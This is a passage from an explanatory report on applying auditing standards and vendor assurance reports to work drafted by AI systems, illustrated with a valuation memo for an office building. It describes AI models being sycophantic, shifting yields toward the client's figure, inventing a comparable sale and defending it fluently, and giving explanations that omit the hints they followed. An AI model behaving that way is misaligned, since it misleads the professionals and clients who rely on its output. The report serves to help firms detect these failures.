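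Safeguards can sometimes fix a problem with an expert's objectivity, but the IESBA concluded in its *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) that none can make up for a lack of competence. Under the FRC's guidance on AI tools, by contrast, heavier review can compensate for a weaker tool. The two positions are compatible because review can fix a poor draft when the reviewer can see what is wrong with it, and the rules on specialists are for cases where the reviewer often can't. So a firm whose reviewers don't know the subject should set a minimum level of measured performance and refuse to use any system that falls below it, however much review the firm plans.

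The objectivity requirement needs more adaptation. A model has no financial or family ties to the client, so it would pass the 15-item questionnaire, but that result would not help the auditor assess its objectivity. Language models tend to agree with views the user has expressed, a bias researchers call sycophancy, and a small change in wording can change their answers. An auditor who asks a model to confirm that $40 million is reasonable may receive a confirmation that a neutral question would not have produced.

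Firms can test for this by running the same task several times with neutral wording, then with a hint that the value is high, then with a hint that it is low. Similarly, one factor the IESBA's ethics rules list for judging the risk of relying on an expert is whether two parties doing the same work would be likely to reach much the same result. Ten more runs of a model may cost a few dollars, far less than a second valuer's fee. But ten matching answers from one model show only that it is consistent, since it may misread a break clause in a lease every time.

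The vendor's interests also matter, because the client may be an investor in the vendor or one of its large customers. More seriously, the client may have used the same AI system to prepare the figure the auditor is checking. ISA 620 warns that when the auditor's expert has played a significant role in preparing the client's information, there may be no way to fix the problem. With AI, this problem is easy to overlook because the auditor and the client may not know which system the other used. If both used the same one, their figures may agree because both contain the same mistake. The auditor can ask the client which system it used.

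Every AI system is affected to some degree by how people phrase a question, so the American sliding scale is probably a better guide than a ban. The more an answer changes with the prompt, the more of its assumptions a person should work out independently.

To understand the field, the reviewer now needs to know what drives the value of an office and where the system tends to go wrong, but not how a neural network works internally. If the model that drafted the memo is wrong about yields, a reviewer who uses it to learn about offices may pick up the same error they are supposed to catch.

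Much of a valuer's engagement letter can go straight into a task specification: the question, the valuation date, the permitted sources and methods, and the form of the report. But a task specification has no other party who agrees to it. A valuer can reply that the question is the wrong one, and can promise to use everything they know that bears on the audit and to report any reservations. Developers and users can instruct a model to do these things, but no one has accepted a commitment to do them. Confidentiality belongs in the contract with the vendor.

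The rules on evaluating the finished work need the least change. Auditors can compare findings with other evidence, re-perform calculations and check published data whether a person or an AI produced the draft. ISA 620 makes an exception for highly technical source data, which the expert may test while the auditor simply asks about the tests. That exception should not carry over to AI drafts. A person should test the important data or at least examine the records of the test.

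### The tests that fail

A valuer's license is evidence of competence, and the risk of losing it gives the valuer a reason to be careful. For an AI system, measured performance can replace the license as evidence, but the risk of losing it has no equivalent, because suspending a model from practice would not make the model more careful.

For similar reasons, personal liability doesn't work as a safeguard with an AI system. A vendor could agree to pay for errors, though standard terms of service tend to disclaim responsibility for accuracy. Such an agreement would give the vendor a reason to improve the product, but it wouldn't make anyone check this particular memo more carefully.

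Questioning is the most awkward check to lose when an AI system takes the place of a specialist. The IESBA treats an expert's ability to explain their inputs, assumptions and methods as a sign of competence, and ISA 620 lists inquiry first among the ways to evaluate an expert's work. A model will readily answer the same questions, but its answer is newly generated text and may not describe how it produced a figure. When researchers plant a hint in a prompt, models often follow the hint and then give an explanation that never mentions it.

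People's explanations can also make their reasoning look more orderly than it was, so they differ from a model's in degree. But a valuer's explanation comes with working papers, a professional reputation and usually some memory of doing the work. For a model, the best substitute is a record of the documents it opened, the searches it made and the calculations it ran. Auditors can check this record and repeat the searches and calculations. Even a complete record may not explain why the model used a yield of 6% rather than 6.5%. The model's own explanation can still be useful as a list of claims to check.

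Valuers and courts have also begun to set limits on AI. QLS Proctor's *Did AI write your accounting expert's report?* explains that international valuation standards require valuers to keep control of the work and apply independent judgment, so AI alone cannot produce a compliant valuation. The Supreme Court of New South Wales goes further by barring experts from using AI to draft any part of a report for litigation without its permission. An expert who gets permission must disclose which sections were drafted with AI, along with the prompts and outputs.

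### Is internal audit a closer model?

A large company employs internal auditors to examine its controls and records. The external auditor may use some of their work under the IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013). Internal auditors are often skilled and know the business well, but the company pays their salaries, so the standard limits reliance on their work.

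How much the external auditor must check depends on how much judgment the work involves, the risk of misstatement, the internal auditors' competence, and how well their position in the company protects their objectivity. The more judgment a task requires, the less the external auditor may rely on internal audit for it. The external auditor must also re-perform some of the work, as IIA Nederland's *New international auditing standard to increase external auditors' scrutiny of internal audit* notes. This means doing it again independently and comparing the results.

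In some countries, internal auditors may also work directly under the external auditor's supervision. Australia prohibits this, according to the AUASB. Where the law allows it, internal auditors must not take part in significant audit judgments or work on matters they have already reported on, according to an online guide from Ciferi.

There is a good case for using ISA 610 as the model for AI. It assumes that the source is useful but not fully independent, which describes an AI system fairly well. It also lets reliance vary from task to task within a piece of work. Above all, it uses re-performance, in which a person does the work again from the source documents. This doesn't depend on a license, a threat of punishment or an honest explanation, so it still works where the tests for specialists fail. It can also expose an omission, because the person may include something the draft left out.

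The main argument against applying ISA 610 to an AI system is that internal auditors work in the external auditor's own field. An external auditor can repeat a test of payroll controls, but can't repeat a valuation without knowing how to value buildings. ISA 610 therefore offers little help when the work is outside the auditor's field, which is the situation ISA 620 covers.

The amount of judgment a task requires is also a weaker guide to how far a firm can rely on the result when AI does the work. When people do the work, routine tasks are usually the safe ones. A language model may get a routine task wrong by inventing a property sale, then discuss the choice of yield intelligently. Reviewers who check only the parts that call for judgment will miss the invented sale. Repeating a few pieces of work is also less informative when errors are scattered unpredictably, although it still gives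 the firm some idea of how common they are.

It seems best to borrow from both standards. ISA 620 provides the minimum level of competence and the list of things to evaluate. ISA 610 provides required re-performance and the principle that people make the significant judgments. Facts that look routine also need checking, which goes beyond what ISA 610 would suggest.

### A valuation memo, test by test

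Suppose the company still reports its suburban office building at $40 million, and the audit firm has an AI system draft a memo that independently estimates the value. The auditor can accept an error of at most $2 million, or 5%.

The audit manager knows that the value depends on rent and yield, but not which yields suburban offices sell at, so the firm needs a specialist whether or not an AI drafts the work. It hires a valuer for half a day to judge the yield, and ISA 620 applies to the valuer as usual.

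**Competence and capability.** The firm has tested the system on suburban offices that later sold. Its estimates were within 5% of the sale price in 90% of cases, above the 85% minimum the firm had set beforehand. For shopping centers, the figure was only 60%, so the firm doesn't allow the system to be used on them. The system can read all the leases and search a database of recent sales.

**Objectivity.** The manager runs the task ten times with the client's figure of $40 million in the prompt, and the system's yields are between 5.9% and 6.1%. In ten runs without the figure, they are between 6.4% and 6.6%. A yield of 6% reproduces the client's $40 million, while 6.5% gives $36.9 million. The client's figure is some evidence of what the building is worth, and the client says it came from a surveyor who did not use AI. But an independent estimate shouldn't depend on the number it is meant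 to check, so the manager leaves the figure out of the prompt.

In the task specification, the manager asks for a value at the year-end based only on the leases and recorded sales, along with a list of every assumption and a note of anything missing.

**Source data.** The manager adds up the rents from the leases without looking at the memo and also gets $2.4 million. The memo cites three nearby sales, but the property records contain only two of them. When the manager asks about the third, the system fluently explains why it is comparable, but its search log shows that it never found such a sale.

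**Assumptions and methods.** Before opening the memo, the valuer chooses a yield of 6.4%, based on the two real sales and knowledge of the area. This gives a value of $37.5 million. The memo's 6.5% yield gives $36.9 million. The two estimates are close, and both are more than $2 million below the client's figure.

**Consistency with other evidence.** The manager then remembers the letter in which the largest tenant, who pays $600,000 a year, gave notice. If the space stayed empty, the rent would fall to $1.8 million, which supports a value of only about $28 million at the valuer's yield. A new tenant will probably move in eventually, so the right figure is between that and the original valuation, and the valuer now has to estimate how long the space will be empty.

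The letter was in another part of the audit file, and nobody had given it to the system or the valuer. PCAOB rules require the auditor to tell a specialist about matters that could affect the specialist's work. If the manager had treated the AI system the same way, it would have had the letter. Neither the test results nor the stable yields showed any sign of the problem, which was far larger than the disagreement over yields.

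Only the valuer could lose a license, and the valuer was responsible only for the yield. The engagement partner is responsible for the opinion, including anything it takes from the memo. The firm saved money by paying for half a day of a valuer's time instead of a full valuation.

### The rule as it would read for AI

The most debatable part of such a rule is whether it should always require a human expert in the field. If a system has a long record of valuing a certain type of building more accurately than valuers do, a human reviewer adds cost and may replace right answers with wrong ones. A firm could reasonably drop the requirement for routine figures with plenty of known outcomes. Most professional deliverables lack such a record, and for many legal opinions and consulting reports none can be built because nobody ever learns the correct answer.

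For deliverables of that sort, a version of ISA 620 adapted to AI, with re-performance added from ISA 610, might read as follows:

> A professional may use work drafted by an AI system only if the following conditions are met. The firm must have measured the system's performance on the same kind of task, and the results must have met a minimum that the firm set in advance. If the firm cannot determine whether the system meets that minimum, the professional must not use the work. The firm must also have tested how much the answer changes with the wording of the prompt and the user's stated view, and a person must independently decide any significant point on which it changes materially. A written specification must define the task. The professional must have considered the vendor's interests, asked whether the client used the same system on the same matter, and supplied all known information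 that could affect the answer. A person with expertise in the field must make or independently evaluate every significant judgment. A person must also check the important facts against their sources, compare the conclusions with everything else known about the matter, and re-perform some of the work. Nobody may rely on the system's explanation as proof of how it reached the result. Using AI does not reduce the signer's sole responsibility for the deliverable.

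## Can assurance reports on outside providers be extended to AI vendors?

Assurance reports can be extended to AI vendors, but they cover only some of what the signer needs to know. An independent auditor can examine how a vendor changes its models, who has access to them and what happens to customers' data. A vendor could pass on all of these points and still supply a draft that includes an invented property sale.

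A firm can test an AI system's output on old cases, but it can rarely inspect the vendor that runs the system. Auditors have the same problem with payroll companies and already use control reports to help with it, so those reports are the obvious model to follow for AI vendors.

### How an auditor relies on a payroll company

Suppose the company that owns the $40 million office building pays its 500 employees through an outside payroll company. Wages are a large figure in the accounts, and the auditor has never seen the computers that calculate them. ISA 402 is the international standard for this situation. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 402* (2011), the New Zealand edition, which conforms to the international text, takes the auditor through these steps:

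1. Understand what the provider does, how much money is involved and what the contract says.
2. Examine the client's own controls over the provider's work.
3. If the auditor still doesn't understand the service well enough, obtain a control report, contact or visit the provider, or send another auditor.
4. If the audit will depend on the provider's controls, obtain evidence that they worked, from a control report that covers their operation or from tests at the provider.
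5. If sufficient evidence is not available, modify the audit opinion.

An auditor may not need a report on a payroll company's controls if the client has its own controls over the payroll company's work. For example, the client might recalculate a sample of payslips and compare the hours it sent with the hours the payroll company processed. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 402* (2018), the auditor can test those checks and may be able to rely on them for some or all of the wage figures, whatever controls the payroll company has.

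Whether the client can check the provider's processing depends on what the standard calls the degree of interaction. A client that authorizes every payment can do so fairly easily. If the provider also initiates the transactions, the client may have nothing to compare the results with. Similarly, a lawyer who asks an AI for a memo on a lease can check the memo against the lease, but one who lets an agentic system choose which of 3,000 contracts to examine may have no independent basis for judging the selection.

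The client's auditor cannot normally cite the control report to support the audit opinion. PCAOB's *AS 2601*, the American counterpart of ISA 402, explains that the provider's auditor has not examined any part of the client's financial statements, so the two auditors cannot divide responsibility for auditing them.

ISA 402 covers only providers used by the company under audit. If the property company uses an AI service to read its leases and enter the rents in its accounts, ISA 402 applies to that service. If the audit firm uses the same product to draft a memo, the product falls under the firm's quality management, which ISQM 1 governs. For tools used by audit firms, law firms and hospitals in their own work, ISA 402 can serve only as a model.

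### What a control report contains

ISAE 3402 is the international standard for auditors who examine a provider. Its American equivalent is the SOC 1 report, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025) describes as an independent assessment of the controls relevant to customers' financial reporting. The provider hires the auditor, and the report contains the provider's description of its system, its written statement about its controls, and the auditor's opinion on both.

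These reports come in two types. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls at a single date. It might state that on June 30 the payroll company required two people to approve any change to its tax tables, but it is not evidence that anyone followed that rule. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, such as January 1 to September 30, and describes the auditor's tests and their results. A customer who hears that a vendor "has a SOC 1" should therefore ask which type it is.

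The provider usually chooses the control objectives, which are the aims its controls should achieve. Under AS 2601, the provider's auditor should be satisfied that the objectives are reasonable, but the opinion covers only those objectives. An AI vendor could therefore obtain a clean report on who may change its model without any objective for the quality of the drafts.

Some control objectives depend on the client. The payroll company may assume that its clients approve employees' hours before sending them. The standards call this approval a complementary user entity control. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3402* (2022), the Malaysian edition of the international standard, requires the report to state that the provider's auditor has not evaluated such controls and that the objectives can be met only if those controls work. The client's auditor has to find out whether the client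 operates them and, if relying on a type 2 report, test them.

A provider may use providers of its own, known as subservice organizations. The control report either includes the subservice organization's controls (the inclusive method) or excludes them (the carve-out method). A carve-out report still covers how the main provider monitors the subservice organization. If an excluded service is relevant to the audit, the client's auditor must apply ISA 402 to it separately.

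Type 2 reports must list every exception the auditor found, even when the auditor concluded that the control objective was met. If the auditor examined 25 program changes and one lacked approval, the report gives both numbers and the nature of the lapse. This is required because an exception that is harmless to most customers may be serious for one. For example, the unapproved change might have affected only overtime on night shifts, which would matter to a customer that runs a night shift.

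A report may also not cover the client's whole financial year. One for January to September leaves three months uncovered if the year ends on December 31. When the gap is significant, PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard on auditing a company's internal controls, requires extra work, including asking the client's managers whether they know of any changes at the provider, such as announcements, new contacts, altered reports or processing errors. The longer the gap and the more important the service, the more evidence the auditor needs. If the testing period falls entirely outside the client's financial year, under ISA 402 the auditor cannot rely on the tests without further procedures.

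### The same arrangement with an AI vendor

Many professional AI products have a similar structure. A small company might sell a product that summarizes leases, while a large developer supplies the model that reads the leases and writes the summaries.

| Part of the audit rules | Payroll example | AI equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service organization | The payroll company | The company that sells the drafting product | The customer may design part of the system by writing prompts |
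| Subservice organization | A data center that the payroll company rents | The developer of the model | The developer's model produces most of the draft |
| Complementary user control | The client approves hours | A person reviews the draft | Review must catch almost every kind of error |
| Control change in mid-period | A new procedure for updating tax tables | A model update | The customer may not notice |
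| Exception | A program change without approval | A prompt change that nobody tested | The effect on past drafts is hard to trace |
| Gap before the year end | October to December | The time between the last tests and sign-off | One update can make the test results obsolete |

Treating human review as a complementary user control can lead to circular reliance. The firm may review drafts lightly because the vendor has a clean control report, while the vendor designs its controls on the assumption that customers review drafts carefully. Each then relies on the other to catch an error such as an invented sale, and the vendor's auditor has tested only the vendor's controls. The firm can resolve this only by testing its own review. For that test, it can use the ISAE 3402 criterion that people with the right competence and authority applied a manual control consistently, which a signature on every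 draft doesn't establish.

The payroll analogy also somewhat favors AI vendors. Approving hours is a narrow task, and the payroll company can do the rest correctly by itself. If an AI vendor's only safeguard against wrong content is the customer's review, the customer is operating the main control.

The inclusive method is generally feasible only if the provider and its subservice organization are related or their contract provides for it. A small product company probably can't persuade a large model developer to let an outside auditor examine the developer's controls, so reports on AI products will usually exclude them. The customer then needs the developer's own control report, if one exists. The customer should also look closely at how the product company monitors the developer, and especially at whether the company tests each new model before switching customers to it.

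A vendor's report may not cover the parts of a system that depend on the customer's choices. ISAE 3402 applies only when the provider can make a statement about whether its controls are suitably designed, which it may be unable to do for a system that a customer designed. By the same reasoning, a vendor can describe how it protects a law firm's prompts but can hardly vouch for what the firm wrote in them.

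The audit profession already has trouble with control reports on new technology. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) notes that when providers' auditors run into difficulties, so do the auditors who use their reports. The problem has been especially serious for companies that use outside custodians to hold their crypto assets. Even so, the board did not prioritize revising ISA 402 for 2024–2027, so firms probably shouldn't wait for a version that covers AI.

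### Why a model update is worse than an ordinary change

A type 2 report must describe relevant changes to the provider's system during the period it covers. Suppose a vendor's report covers January to September, the vendor installs a new model on November 3, and a lawyer signs an AI-drafted opinion on December 4. The report's evidence that the vendor tests and approves changes still has some value in December, because the new model probably went through the same procedure. But any accuracy results for the old model may no longer describe what the lawyer is using.

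Asking a firm's managers whether they know of changes at the vendor also works less well with AI. A payroll client may notice a new report format or a different contact person, but a new AI model can take the same prompts and produce memos in the same layout, so the managers could honestly answer that they know of no change.

The firm should therefore keep its own record of which model version and prompt produced each draft. ISA 402 similarly warns that when a client has no independent records, a confirmation from the provider merely repeats the provider's own records.

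### Testing a program once and relying on it later

American auditors have a rule that would save a great deal of work if it applied to AI. AS 2201 allows "benchmarking" of fully automated controls, which generally do not break down through human failure. The auditor tests the control once to establish a baseline and can rely on it in later years without repeating the test, provided that:

- the auditor verifies that the control has not changed;
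- the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective, and the auditor continues to test them.

For example, an auditor might test a program in 2024 that blocks any invoice above $10,000 without a purchase order, and find that it works. In 2025 and 2026, the auditor could skip the test after confirming from a reliable record that nobody has altered the program. The PCAOB sets no fixed interval for a new baseline, but Protiviti (2022), a consulting firm, considers three years generally appropriate. It also advises a new baseline after significant configuration changes and notes that automated controls in high-risk areas such as revenue typically do not qualify for this approach.

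The rule suits a program that gives the same answer every time, which a language model may not do. If a model misreads a certain break clause in one run out of five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can fail on a lease with unfamiliar wording, and professionals receive unfamiliar documents all the time. The PCAOB recognizes a simple version of this problem, noting that a control designed for files containing only positive amounts may stop working when negative ones appear.

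An automated control may also depend on data outside the program. The PCAOB's example is an interest calculation that relies on a table of rates. An AI draft can depend on the prompt, the uploaded documents, a search index and the settings of several tools, any of which may change while the model stays the same.

Silent updates, which a vendor makes without telling its customers, undermine the rule further. Benchmarking can be especially effective for purchased software when the vendor doesn't let customers alter the source code, because changes are then unlikely. Customers usually can't alter a model that runs on the vendor's computers either, but the vendor can replace it overnight, so the restriction on customers gives auditors little reason to believe the model is unchanged.

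Version pinning restores some of the stability that benchmarking needs. The firm keeps using one dated version of the model until it chooses to switch. Several developers offer this to business customers, though they eventually retire old versions. The firm must also keep its prompts, settings and tools the same, because pinning only keeps the model from changing. Pinning doesn't make the output identical from run to run or guarantee that the next lease will resemble the test cases.

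Repeat testing addresses much of the remaining problem. The firm keeps a set of old files with known answers, runs each through the system several times, and repeats the test on a schedule and before any version change. This gives the firm a current error rate, while a baseline test shows only that the system passed once.

The overall error rate can stay the same even when the types of error change in a way that affects reviewers. Say the old version makes 12 errors on 200 files: 10 wrong rents and 2 missing guarantees. The new version also makes 12, but 2 are wrong rents and 10 are missing guarantees. The error rate is 6% both times, but the new errors are harder to catch because most are omissions. So the firm should compare errors by type and tell reviewers what has changed.

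A firm that pins a model version also keeps that version's faults. Because models are improving quickly, a firm that stays on one version for a year may end up with more errors than one that updates. It is probably best to pin the current version, test its successor on the same files as part of recertification, and switch on a chosen date. Benchmarking still suits the ordinary software around the model, such as a fixed rule that rejects a table whose figures don't add up.

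### What a vendor's control report can and cannot show

A good type 2 report on an AI vendor could provide evidence that:

- the vendor tested and approved model and prompt changes before releasing them;
- only authorized people could alter the system or read customers' files;
- the vendor kept each customer's documents separate and deleted them when it had promised to;
- staff recorded failures and followed them up.

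Professionals need this evidence and mostly can't gather it themselves. A law firm must keep client information confidential but has no practical way to inspect a vendor's servers. Change control matters for accuracy too, because a firm's tests are of little use if the vendor can replace the model without notice.

However, good controls are much weaker evidence of correct output for a language model than for a payroll program. If the payroll formulas and hours are right and nobody has tampered with the program, the wages should be right. Even if an AI vendor runs an approved model on complete documents, under perfect access controls, the resulting memo can misstate the rent.

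One possible remedy is a control objective about accuracy. A vendor might state that its product finds at least 95% of break clauses in a defined set of leases, and an auditor could re-run the test. This would be valuable, especially for small firms that can't build a large test set, but it would only measure average performance on leases the vendor chose. The rule on exceptions would make the report much more useful, because the auditor would have to list every failure, even when the product passed, and reviewers would learn which clauses to check first.

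An indemnity, a vendor's promise to compensate customers for certain losses, doesn't fill the gap either. The FRC's edition of ISA 402 explains that an indemnity is not directly relevant to the risk of misstatement, although it may affect whether the client could survive the loss.

### What assurance AI vendors can obtain

SOC 1 and ISAE 3402 cover only controls relevant to financial reporting, so they don't fit a product that drafts legal opinions or clinical notes. The nearest alternative is a SOC 2 report. Moore Kingston Smith's *ISAE 3000 and ISAE 3402 explained* treats it as equivalent to a report under ISAE 3000, the general international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information.

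SOC 2 reports, which come as type 1 or type 2, can cover five areas: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is always included, and the vendor chooses among the others. Processing integrity is the closest to draft quality, since it concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized, but it is measured against the vendor's own objectives. Because the area is optional, a buyer should check the report's scope before relying on it.

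ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organizations manage AI. An outside body certifies a company by checking whether it has suitable policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and effects on people, and monitors its systems. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly surveillance audits. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic had both announced certifications by January 2025. In July 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, added requirements for the certifiers themselves. Certification is reasonable evidence that a vendor manages AI in an organized way, but it does not involve grading a sample of the legal memos the vendor's AI drafts.

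Government programs vary more. In February 2025, Singapore launched a Global AI Assurance Pilot that paired 17 organizations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested complete applications in their intended settings, which is closer to what a signer needs than a check of the vendor's policies. The British government's roadmap of September 2025 focuses on the people who provide AI assurance and plans a code of ethics and a skills framework for them. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test leading models, but mainly for security risks such as the ability to help with cyberattacks, so a good result is weak evidence of how well a model reads leases.

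None of these schemes gives a professional the kind of detailed evidence that a type 2 report gives a payroll client's auditor about the process that produced the figures in the accounts. In its guidance, the FRC sensibly accepts that third-party assurance may provide valuable information about a tool, but notes that a firm may still test the tool for its own use.

### The rule as it would read for AI

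How strict such a rule should be about silent updates is open to argument. Banning every product without version pinning would exclude many useful tools, and a person who checks a short summary line by line against its source is protected whichever model wrote it. The rule should therefore allow unpinned tools when the firm checks the whole output and does not rely on earlier tests:

A firm may use an assurance report on an AI vendor's controls as evidence about those controls, but not as evidence that a draft is correct. The auditor who issued the report must be competent and independent of the vendor, and must have tested the relevant controls over a suitable period. The firm must read the control objectives, the exceptions and the controls that the vendor expects customers to operate, and must test how well it operates those customer controls, including human review. If the report excludes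 the model developer, the firm must obtain separate evidence about the developer or do more testing itself. The firm must also find out what changed between the end of the report's period and sign-off. It may rely on earlier tests of the system only while the model, prompts, settings and tools remain materially unchanged, and it must repeat the tests at set intervals and after any material change. If the vendor will not keep the version fixed or give notice of changes, a person must check the whole draft against its sources. The signer remains fully responsible for the deliverable, even if the firm has an assurance report or an indemnity.

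## When does AI output count as evidence?

AI output counts as evidence only after someone has done enough work to know it is reliable for the purpose at hand. A memo that a model drafted from a lease is a set of claims about the lease. A report on the vendor's controls doesn't show that those claims are true, so someone still has to check them against the lease.

Auditors have two main standards on evidence, ISA 500 internationally and the PCAOB's AS 1105 in the United States. Both predate AI drafting, but they address how much a piece of information can support, which any signer has to judge.

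### What makes evidence good enough

Both standards require sufficient and appropriate evidence. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness to its quality, which consists of relevance and reliability. The lease on the office building is relevant to how much rent the tenant owes, but not to whether the tenant has paid. The auditor needs bank records to check that.

Under ISA 500, having more evidence may not make up for its poor quality. This is easy to forget with AI because extra output is so easy to produce. Ten AI summaries of one lease are still evidence from one lease, and all ten are wrong if the lease is a forgery.

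AS 1105 contains some general rules about reliability, which ISA 500 largely shares:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it.
- Information that the company produces is more reliable when its controls over that information work.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives indirectly.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies or scans, which depend on the controls over the conversion.

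These rules mostly concern the chance that information changed on its way to the auditor. A letter that a bank sends straight to the auditor has little opportunity to change. If the bank instead writes to the client and a clerk types the balance into a spreadsheet, the information could change at two points. An AI summary of a lease is further from the original than a scan is, because a scanner may blur a digit but a model rewrites every sentence. The summary can't be more reliable than the lease, and only testing or checking can establish how much less reliable it is.

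Paragraph .10A of AS 1105 covers one of these indirect routes, in which a company gives the auditor electronic information that the company received from someone else, such as customer orders or bank data. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it. The auditor must then either test whether the company changed the information, and evaluate the effect of any changes, or test the company's controls over it. The paragraph is part of the PCAOB's recent rule change on electronic data. To help firms apply it, the PCAOB (2025) issued a policy statement in September 2025 and published staff examples on October 1.

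The paragraph fits a common use of AI well, though it was not written for AI. Suppose the property company receives 300 bank statements as PDFs, uses an AI tool to turn them into a spreadsheet, and gives the spreadsheet to the auditor. The tool is part of the company's processing, and a misread digit is a modification, even if unintended. The auditor can compare a sample of rows with the statements, or test how the company checks the tool's work.

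### What the August 2026 proposal would change

On August 5, the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to ISA 500 and two related standards. The consultation closes on December 15, 2026.

The proposal would redefine audit evidence. ISA 500 currently defines it as information the auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the opinion. Under that definition, an AI memo that the auditor relied on is evidence, however poor. Under the proposal, information becomes evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. In a March paper on an earlier draft, the AUASB (2026) explains this as an "input-output model", in which information is the input and evidence is the output. An AI memo merely saved to the audit file would be an input.

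The procedures that turn information into evidence include evaluating its relevance and reliability. The AICPA (2023), the American accountants' institute, generally agreed with the approach but found some circularity in an earlier draft, because that evaluation might sometimes be the only procedure needed. A reviewer might read an AI memo, find it plausible and treat the reading as the procedure.

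Other parts of the proposal make this harder to justify. Auditors would have to evaluate relevance and reliability, which the current standard only requires them to consider. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper, lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would decide which of these matter for the procedure's purpose. A new paragraph would then require them to test controls that address the information's reliability or perform other procedures on it. Reading the memo and finding it plausible would be a weak response to that requirement.

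The attributes apply fairly well to AI drafts. In the valuation memo, a missing tenant is a completeness problem, and a yield that moves toward the client's figure when that figure is in the prompt is a bias problem. Credibility is harder to apply because auditors tend to judge it by who the source is and what the source has to lose.

The proposal does less about automated tools. It replaces the term "automated tools and techniques" with "technological tools", to match the quality management standards. The IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2026) had listed the problems with the old term as high priority. An appendix would offer guidance on using such tools, but the proposal includes no requirements specific to them. The AUASB reports that the IAASB wanted standards that stay current as technology changes. The Australians had complained in 2023 that the previous draft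 lacked a focus on technology.

A small wording change in ISA 330, the standard on responding to risks, may matter more. Substantive procedures are meant to detect misstatements, and the current definition limits them to two types: detailed tests of individual items, and comparisons of recorded figures with what the auditor would expect. The revised definition would "include" those two types, which leaves room for new techniques, as the AUASB explains. An AI tool that reads every contract, but none conclusively, doesn't fit neatly into either type.

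None of this will apply soon. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027, and they would take effect about 18 months after approval at the earliest. For companies that report by calendar year, that probably means the audit of the 2030 accounts. In its New Zealand consultation, *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), the XRB expects that some audits will need extra work to establish that information is reliable, and that costs will be proportionately higher for small firms.

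### Three roles that AI output can have

Under either text, the work that an AI output needs depends on what the auditor is using it for.

AI output may be information that the client gives the auditor. If a property company used AI to enter the rents from its leases into a schedule, its auditor needs evidence that the schedule is accurate and complete, as with anything else the company produces. The use of AI only changes which errors are likely.

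AI output may be the result of the auditor's own procedure. Suppose the audit firm's tool compares 10,000 invoices with delivery notes and reports 12 mismatches. The report is the auditor's evidence that the other 9,988 match. The FRC expects an auditor who relies on output in this way to evaluate the quantity and quality of the evidence obtained, as well as its reliability. The firm also needs to know how many mismatches the tool tends to miss. The stronger the firm's grounds for believing that the tool made the comparison correctly, the better the case that the auditor obtained this evidence directly, which AS 1105 favors.

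AI output may instead be a pointer to evidence held elsewhere. An auditor who reads in an AI-drafted note that clause 14 lets the tenant leave in June can check clause 14, and the clause is the evidence. A pointer doesn't have to be very reliable, because following a wrong one wastes only a few minutes.

An AI output can become evidence without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an auditor checks the first 20 citations in an AI memo, finds them all correct and stops checking. From then on, the auditor is treating the memo as evidence because those 20 citations were correct. That might be reasonable for minor points. But if the tool gets 5% of citations wrong, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that the first 20 are all correct.

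### Tracing revenue back to the contracts

The FRC's contract-scoring tool, described earlier, shows how this works in practice. Auditors often test a sample of sales contracts to find out whether the client recorded the revenue correctly, and the tool chooses which contracts to test:

1. Software divides the contracts into indexed passages.
2. A language model extracts passages that may indicate risk. Some count as soon as they appear, such as a bonus, a refund right or an unusually long term.
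3. The model evaluates the passages that need judgment, using a separate prompt for each indicator. One such question is whether the contract bundles several distinct goods or services. It is instructed to refer uncertain cases to a person.
4. An ordinary calculation turns the indicators into a risk score. Contracts that score above a threshold become the sample.
5. The auditor tests those contracts in detail and can see which indicators led to each selection.

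The score only identifies which contracts to examine. The evidence about revenue from those contracts comes from step 5. For example, a client that makes elevators might have recorded $1.2 million of revenue this year from one contract. The tool selects that contract because its price covers both an elevator and three years of maintenance.

| Claim | What the auditor traces it to |
|---|---|
| The price includes $300,000 for maintenance | The signed contract and any amendments |
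| Maintenance runs for three years from next January 1 | The maintenance clause |
| The customer accepted the elevator on December 10 | The customer's acceptance certificate |
| The company recorded the full $1.2 million this year | The accounting records |

If $300,000 is a fair price for the maintenance, only $900,000 belongs in this year's revenue, and the company has overstated it by $300,000. That conclusion does not rest on the score. Two of the four claims also depend on documents outside the contract, so even a perfect AI summary of the contract would not have been enough.

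The scores do serve as evidence about the contracts the tool does not select. If the client has 400 contracts and the tool selects 40, the auditor leaves the other 360 out of the detailed testing because their scores are low. The hypothetical firm in the FRC example treats the tool's performance in pre-release testing as a good proxy for its performance on live audits. The firm can also lower the threshold, which puts more contracts in the sample and makes it less likely that a risky one is missed.

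The proxy is weaker if this client's contracts are unlike those in the tests. A random sample of unselected contracts would give the auditor evidence about this client, though not conclusive evidence. If 16 of the 360 were misstated, a random sample of 60 would miss all 16 about one time in 20.

The tool also can't score a document it never received. The client may have left out a contract, or a side letter that lets the customer return the elevator. To find a missing contract, the auditor can start from the recorded revenue and ask for the contract behind each amount. Asking customers to confirm the terms is a better way to find a side letter.

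### Wrong content and missing content

The misread clause is an error of commission and the absent document is an error of omission, a distinction that Williams (2026) draws for legal drafts in *From Process to Evidence*. Williams works at a New York appellate court and the University at Buffalo, and studied the New York court system's rules and guidance on AI. A lawyer can check errors of commission, such as an invented citation or a misstated holding, against the record because they appear in the draft. Williams concludes that the only way to find errors of omission, such as a missing binding precedent, is to redo the work, and that reviewing the output can't meet the lawyer's duty "even in principle".

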